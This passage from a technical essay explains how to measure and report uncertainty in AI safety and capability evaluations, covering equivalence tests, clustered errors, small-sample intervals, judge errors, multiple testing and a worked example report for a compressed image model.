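Kaur's limit for rare harms applies to fixed lists of prompts. Searching for failures and adapting to what is found can provide far more evidence per trial. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding a failure in a dangerous model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one. If the search finds none, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It would take about 4,400 random prompts with no harmful output to provide the same evidence if the dangerous model's harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable model's is 0.05%.

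This advantage depends on the search succeeding much less often on acceptable models. If it succeeded on 85% of them, a failed search would have a ratio of only 0.67, and at 90% a failed search would provide no evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and measuring the real ones requires running the search on reference models known to be dangerous or acceptable. The whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

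A search that finds a failure shows that the model can fail, but "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability" (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a failure using outputs from a modified copy of the model that fails more often. To correct for the higher failure rate, the evaluator weights each failure by the real model's probability of producing that output divided by the copy's. Suppose a failure has probability 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 100 in the copy. In 5,000 outputs, the copy fails about 50 times. If each failure has a weight of 1/100, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used this method to match direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Dobi and colleagues use a similar correction when they sample risky content more often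 than the rest.

The method works only if the copy produces the same kinds of failure as the real model. In one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues found that the copy's failures included none of the programs in which the real model failed, and the weighted estimate was about 1% of the rate they counted directly. Their own method, which extrapolates from how the failure rate changes as the modification gets weaker, came within a factor of three in 37 of 41 cases. But they tested it only on short pieces of code from versions of one small model, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

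## How safety evaluations should report uncertainty

Readers can check a preservation claim only if its authors publish the figures behind it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh proposes that every such claim include five things:

1. a margin declared in advance;
2. the result of a paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. the disagreement rate beside the net change;
4. the number of items used and the number that the margin requires;
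5. the result for each item.

Singh applies this to the two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B that answered 1,000 GSM8K questions. The usual report would give only their scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller report, which required no new experiment, adds a margin of ±2 points and the disagreement rate, and shows that 1,000 questions are far too few for that margin.

A report should include the interval that its equivalence test uses. The fuller report gives a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 points, but the test uses a 90% interval. Rescaling the published interval puts the lower end of the 90% interval at about −2.0, almost exactly at the margin, so a reader still can't tell whether the test would pass.

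### Further details for images and safety tests

Image metrics and safety tests need some entries that Singh's list does not include.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Estimator, software version and embedding | Programs compute different quantities under the same name |
| Numbers of generated and reference images | Bias and noise depend on both |
| Score of the original model against a fresh batch of its own images | An unchanged model does not score zero on a biased metric |
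| Seeds for training, intervention and generation | The error bar covers only what varied |
| Temperature, system prompt and the company serving the model | Each can change the outputs |
| Judge's error rates on each model's outputs | A judge can be less accurate on one model than on the other |
| Results for the groups most likely to be harmed | An average can hide their losses |

The random seed used in fine-tuning can substantially change a model's safety score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, then gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, two versions of Llama 3.2 1B that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, though randomness in the answers contributed to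 the gap. Scores from repeated tests of a single model also generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so an evaluator who reruns only the original model may underestimate the noise in the comparison.

Evaluators also need to check the judge's accuracy on both models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on the original model's fluent answers could have mistaken a loss of coherence for a loss of safety. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the original model's harmless answers and 3% of the modified model's, the measured rate of harm rises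 by about two percentage points even when the true rate is low and unchanged.

The choice of scoring rule can change an evaluation's findings. Gringras rescored some answers with a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. Using this classifier instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses judge errors with a framework that assesses the judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the evaluator's main question.

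### Grouped prompts and repeated answers

Questions about the same passage, like prompts built from one template, are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors, a common remedy in the social sciences, to language model evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

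For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator:

1. subtracts the original's mark from the altered model's on each prompt;
2. subtracts the average change from each of these differences;
3. adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total;
4. adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts.

Suppose a safety test has 100 request templates with ten wordings each. The altered model starts to fail every wording of three templates and to pass every wording of three others, so the net change is zero and the disagreement rate is 6%. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.77 points and a 90% interval of ±1.3 points, which fits inside a 2-point equivalence margin. Clustering by template raises the standard error to √(6 × 10²)/1,000, or 2.4 points, and widens the interval to ±4.0 points, so the apparent equivalence came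 only from counting each template ten times. Reports should state the number of groups as well as the number of prompts.

Repeated answers to one prompt form a group too. Miller averages them for each prompt and computes the standard error from those averages. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, K answers per prompt reduce the variance of the score to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number can remove more than two thirds.

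Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's chance of refusal from 95% to 60% on every harmful prompt, and the model's first word decides whether it refuses. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the more likely word, so it refuses every time both before and after the intervention. An evaluation at that setting would miss the rise in harmful answers from 5% to 40% at the normal temperature.

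The right interval also depends on which prompts the claim covers. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Wang does. The usual standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed set. Two models could therefore be equivalent on a test's 500 prompts while the evidence about similar prompts is inconclusive. An evaluation report should state whether its claim covers the fixed set or the wider population.

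NIST also tried a regression that estimates how difficult each question is. With results from 22 models, the regression gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. UK AISI has a related Bayesian framework, HiBayES, for small tests with several levels of grouping. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that methods that ignore grouping can produce spurious differences between models. The hierarchical Bayesian method was the most stable on a test of AI agents.

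These models typically pull the estimate for a group with few prompts towards the overall average. If most groups are unchanged, this makes a small, badly affected group look less damaged, so a report that claims preservation should also give that group's unadjusted result.

### Intervals for small test sets

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time.

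The interval fails most visibly when a model gets everything right. If the model refuses all 20 harmful requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. For 20 refusals out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

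The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After S successes in N trials, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Here the interval is 84% to 99.9%.

The choice of interval also matters when there are a few failures. If a model refuses 98 of 100 requests, the usual interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. If a developer requires the lower bound to be at least 95%, the model passes with the usual interval but fails with the Wilson interval.

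*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports more recent simulations that also favour the Wilson interval, along with the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a slightly different starting assumption. The simulations scored each interval by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value.

In a paired comparison, the usual interval for the change also has zero width if two models get the same marks on all 50 prompts of a test. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so accuracy could have moved by up to 5.8 points in either direction. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that includes the correlation between the two models' marks. This calculation can also give the probability that the change is smaller than the margin, which readers often want to know.

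Their simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because they drew the true rates from the distribution the Bayesian method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the usual ones. Miller recommends the usual interval, but only for large numbers of questions, so there is little disagreement about big benchmarks.

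### Many benchmarks at once

A developer who claims that an intervention preserved performance on all ten benchmarks needs a successful equivalence test on each one, with no correction for multiple testing. If performance on any benchmark changed by more than its margin, the test for that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly accepting the whole claim is also at most 5%.

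Requiring an intervention to pass all ten tests lowers power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless intervention passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising this to 80% requires 97.8% power per test, which takes about 80% more items. With a 2-point margin and 12% disagreement, each benchmark needs about 4,600 items instead of about 2,570.

Testing ten benchmarks for harm at a 5% significance level produces at least one false alarm 40% of the time when the intervention is harmless. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by testing each benchmark at 0.5%. But a loss that a single one-sided test at 5% would detect 80% of the time is then detected only 46% of the time. A report of no significant harm is therefore even weaker evidence that performance was preserved if the developer applied the correction.

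The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the tenth. It flags every benchmark up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to about 5%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the procedure to its main tests and treats separate analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory. Separating main tests from exploratory ones is useful in a safety report, as long as the developer does it before seeing the results.

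Equivalence tests need a correction when a developer reports only the benchmarks that passed. If a developer tested ten benchmarks and every true change was exactly at its margin, at least one test would pass 40% of the time. The tests should therefore be stricter, for example by using 99% intervals instead of 90% ones.

### Official guidance and developers' reports

Official guidance is better on measuring uncertainty than on interpreting small changes. In January 2026 the US institute released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. In November the institute asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

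Ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, produced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They recommend that evaluators:

- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals;
- use a power calculation to choose the number of items where possible;
- check automated judges against human labels;
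- keep full logs, along with the model version and settings;
- use separate data for tuning the test and for the final result.

They also warn that a provider may serve a quantized or misconfigured version of a model, which average scores may not reveal. But their document excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Evaluators who follow it therefore still have no official answer to how large a fall in refusals is acceptable.

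Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models shows why evaluations should explain how they calculated their error bars. The report gave confidence intervals for many benchmarks, which was unusual at the time. Miller points out that the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because they ignored the grouping of questions by passage. Others were too wide, because Meta applied a formula for right-or-wrong marks to scores that allow partial credit. Meta gave no intervals for metrics that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Bowyer and colleagues show that a Bayesian calculation can supply them.

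Rounded percentages in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, need similar care. For example, readers can't use the 0.0% in the card for GPT-6 Astra to bound the true rate unless they know the number of trials, and one failure in 3,000 trials would also round to 0.0%.

A model card that describes a model as similar to its predecessor should give a paired interval for the change and the largest rise in harmful answers that the developer considers acceptable. Suppose each model refused 98.5% of 400 harmful requests. From these percentages alone, the 90% interval for the change is about ±1.4 points, so the rate of harmful answers could have risen from 1.5% to nearly 3%. A paired interval, which compares the two models' results on each request, might be considerably narrower.

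The comparison also covers only the settings tested. Gringras notes that safety benchmarks in model cards usually test models with direct prompts, although many users run models inside scaffolds. In that study, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the overall share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points.

### Cost and false precision

Developers may object to the cost of such reports, most of which comes from generating and judging enough outputs. The calculations add little expense because software such as *evalci* (2026) computes paired and clustered intervals from a table of individual results. A developer who can't afford enough outputs can still publish the interval and say that the test was too small to be conclusive.

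If a developer publishes individual results, the test prompts may enter the training data of later models, and the outputs of a safety test may themselves be dangerous. The developer can instead release a table that lists an anonymous number for each prompt, the prompt's group, and both models' marks. Readers can recompute the interval and the disagreement rate from that table, but they can't check whether the judge marked the outputs correctly, so an outside evaluator should have access to the outputs.

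A narrow interval can make a result look more certain than it is. Gringras found that asking the same questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. The two forms were also scored differently, so the gap reflects both the question form and the scoring. An interval of ±1 point for one form does not include this uncertainty, and adding questions in that form would only narrow the interval further.

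A report should include the interval, because a score alone looks even more precise, but it should also list the sources of uncertainty the interval leaves out and repeat the comparison with another judge or question format. If the conclusion changes, the report should give both results. Gringras planned 18 combinations of analysis choices in advance to check for such changes.

### One claim, written twice

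Suppose a developer compresses an image generator to 4 bits. The usual published claim might read:

> Compression to 4 bits preserves the model's behaviour. FID changed only from 21.4 to 21.5, object accuracy from 81.0% to 80.7%, and the rate of unsafe images from 2.0% to 2.3%.

A full report of the same invented evaluation could begin with a table:

| Measure | Sample per model | Original | 4-bit | Change, 90% interval | Margin | Verdict |
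|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID-infinity | 5 sets of 50,000 images | 20.80 | 20.90 | −0.01 to +0.21 | ±0.3 | Equivalent |
| Object accuracy | 3,000 prompts in 1,000 groups | 81.0% | 80.7% | −1.6 to +0.9 points | ±2 points | Equivalent |
| Unsafe images | 2,000 prompts about people | 2.0% | 2.3% | −0.3 to +0.9 points | ±0.5 points | Undecided |
| Accuracy for wheelchair users | 400 prompts | 70.0% | 59.0% | −14.5 to −7.5 points | ±5 points | Worse |

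The text below it would supply the rest:

> The evaluators fixed the prompts, margins and tests before generating any images. They computed FID-infinity from Inception embeddings, using 30,000 COCO photographs as the reference set and fresh seeds for every set of images. For the other three measures, both models received the same prompts and seeds. Their marks differed on 10.0% of the object prompts, 2.3% of the safety prompts and 19.0% of the wheelchair prompts, while rerunning the original model changed 0.2% of its marks. The interval for object accuracy accounts for groups of related prompts. Human raters, who did not know which model had made each image, agreed with the object classifier on 96% of the original's images and 95% of the 4-bit model's. They confirmed that every flagged image was unsafe and found no unsafe images among 1,000 unflagged ones from each model, so up to 0.3% of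 unflagged images could still be unsafe. The intervals do not include these judging errors. The results apply to this checkpoint at its default settings and do not support a general claim that compression preserved the model's behaviour. The appendix lists the software versions and seeds, and a table of marks for every prompt accompanies this report.

The verdict is "worse" only if the whole interval is beyond the margin on the harmful side. An interval that crosses the margin is undecided, even if it excludes zero. With a 2-point margin, for example, an interval from −3 to −1 points shows that accuracy probably fell, but not whether it fell too far. The wording for each verdict could be:

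- **Equivalent:** "Object accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction (90% interval −1.6 to +0.9)."
- **Worse:** "Accuracy on prompts about wheelchair users fell by more than 5 points (90% interval −14.5 to −7.5)."
- **Undecided:** "The rate of unsafe images may have risen by more than 0.5 points (90% interval −0.3 to +0.9). If the true rate is unchanged, a test would need about 7,900 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence."
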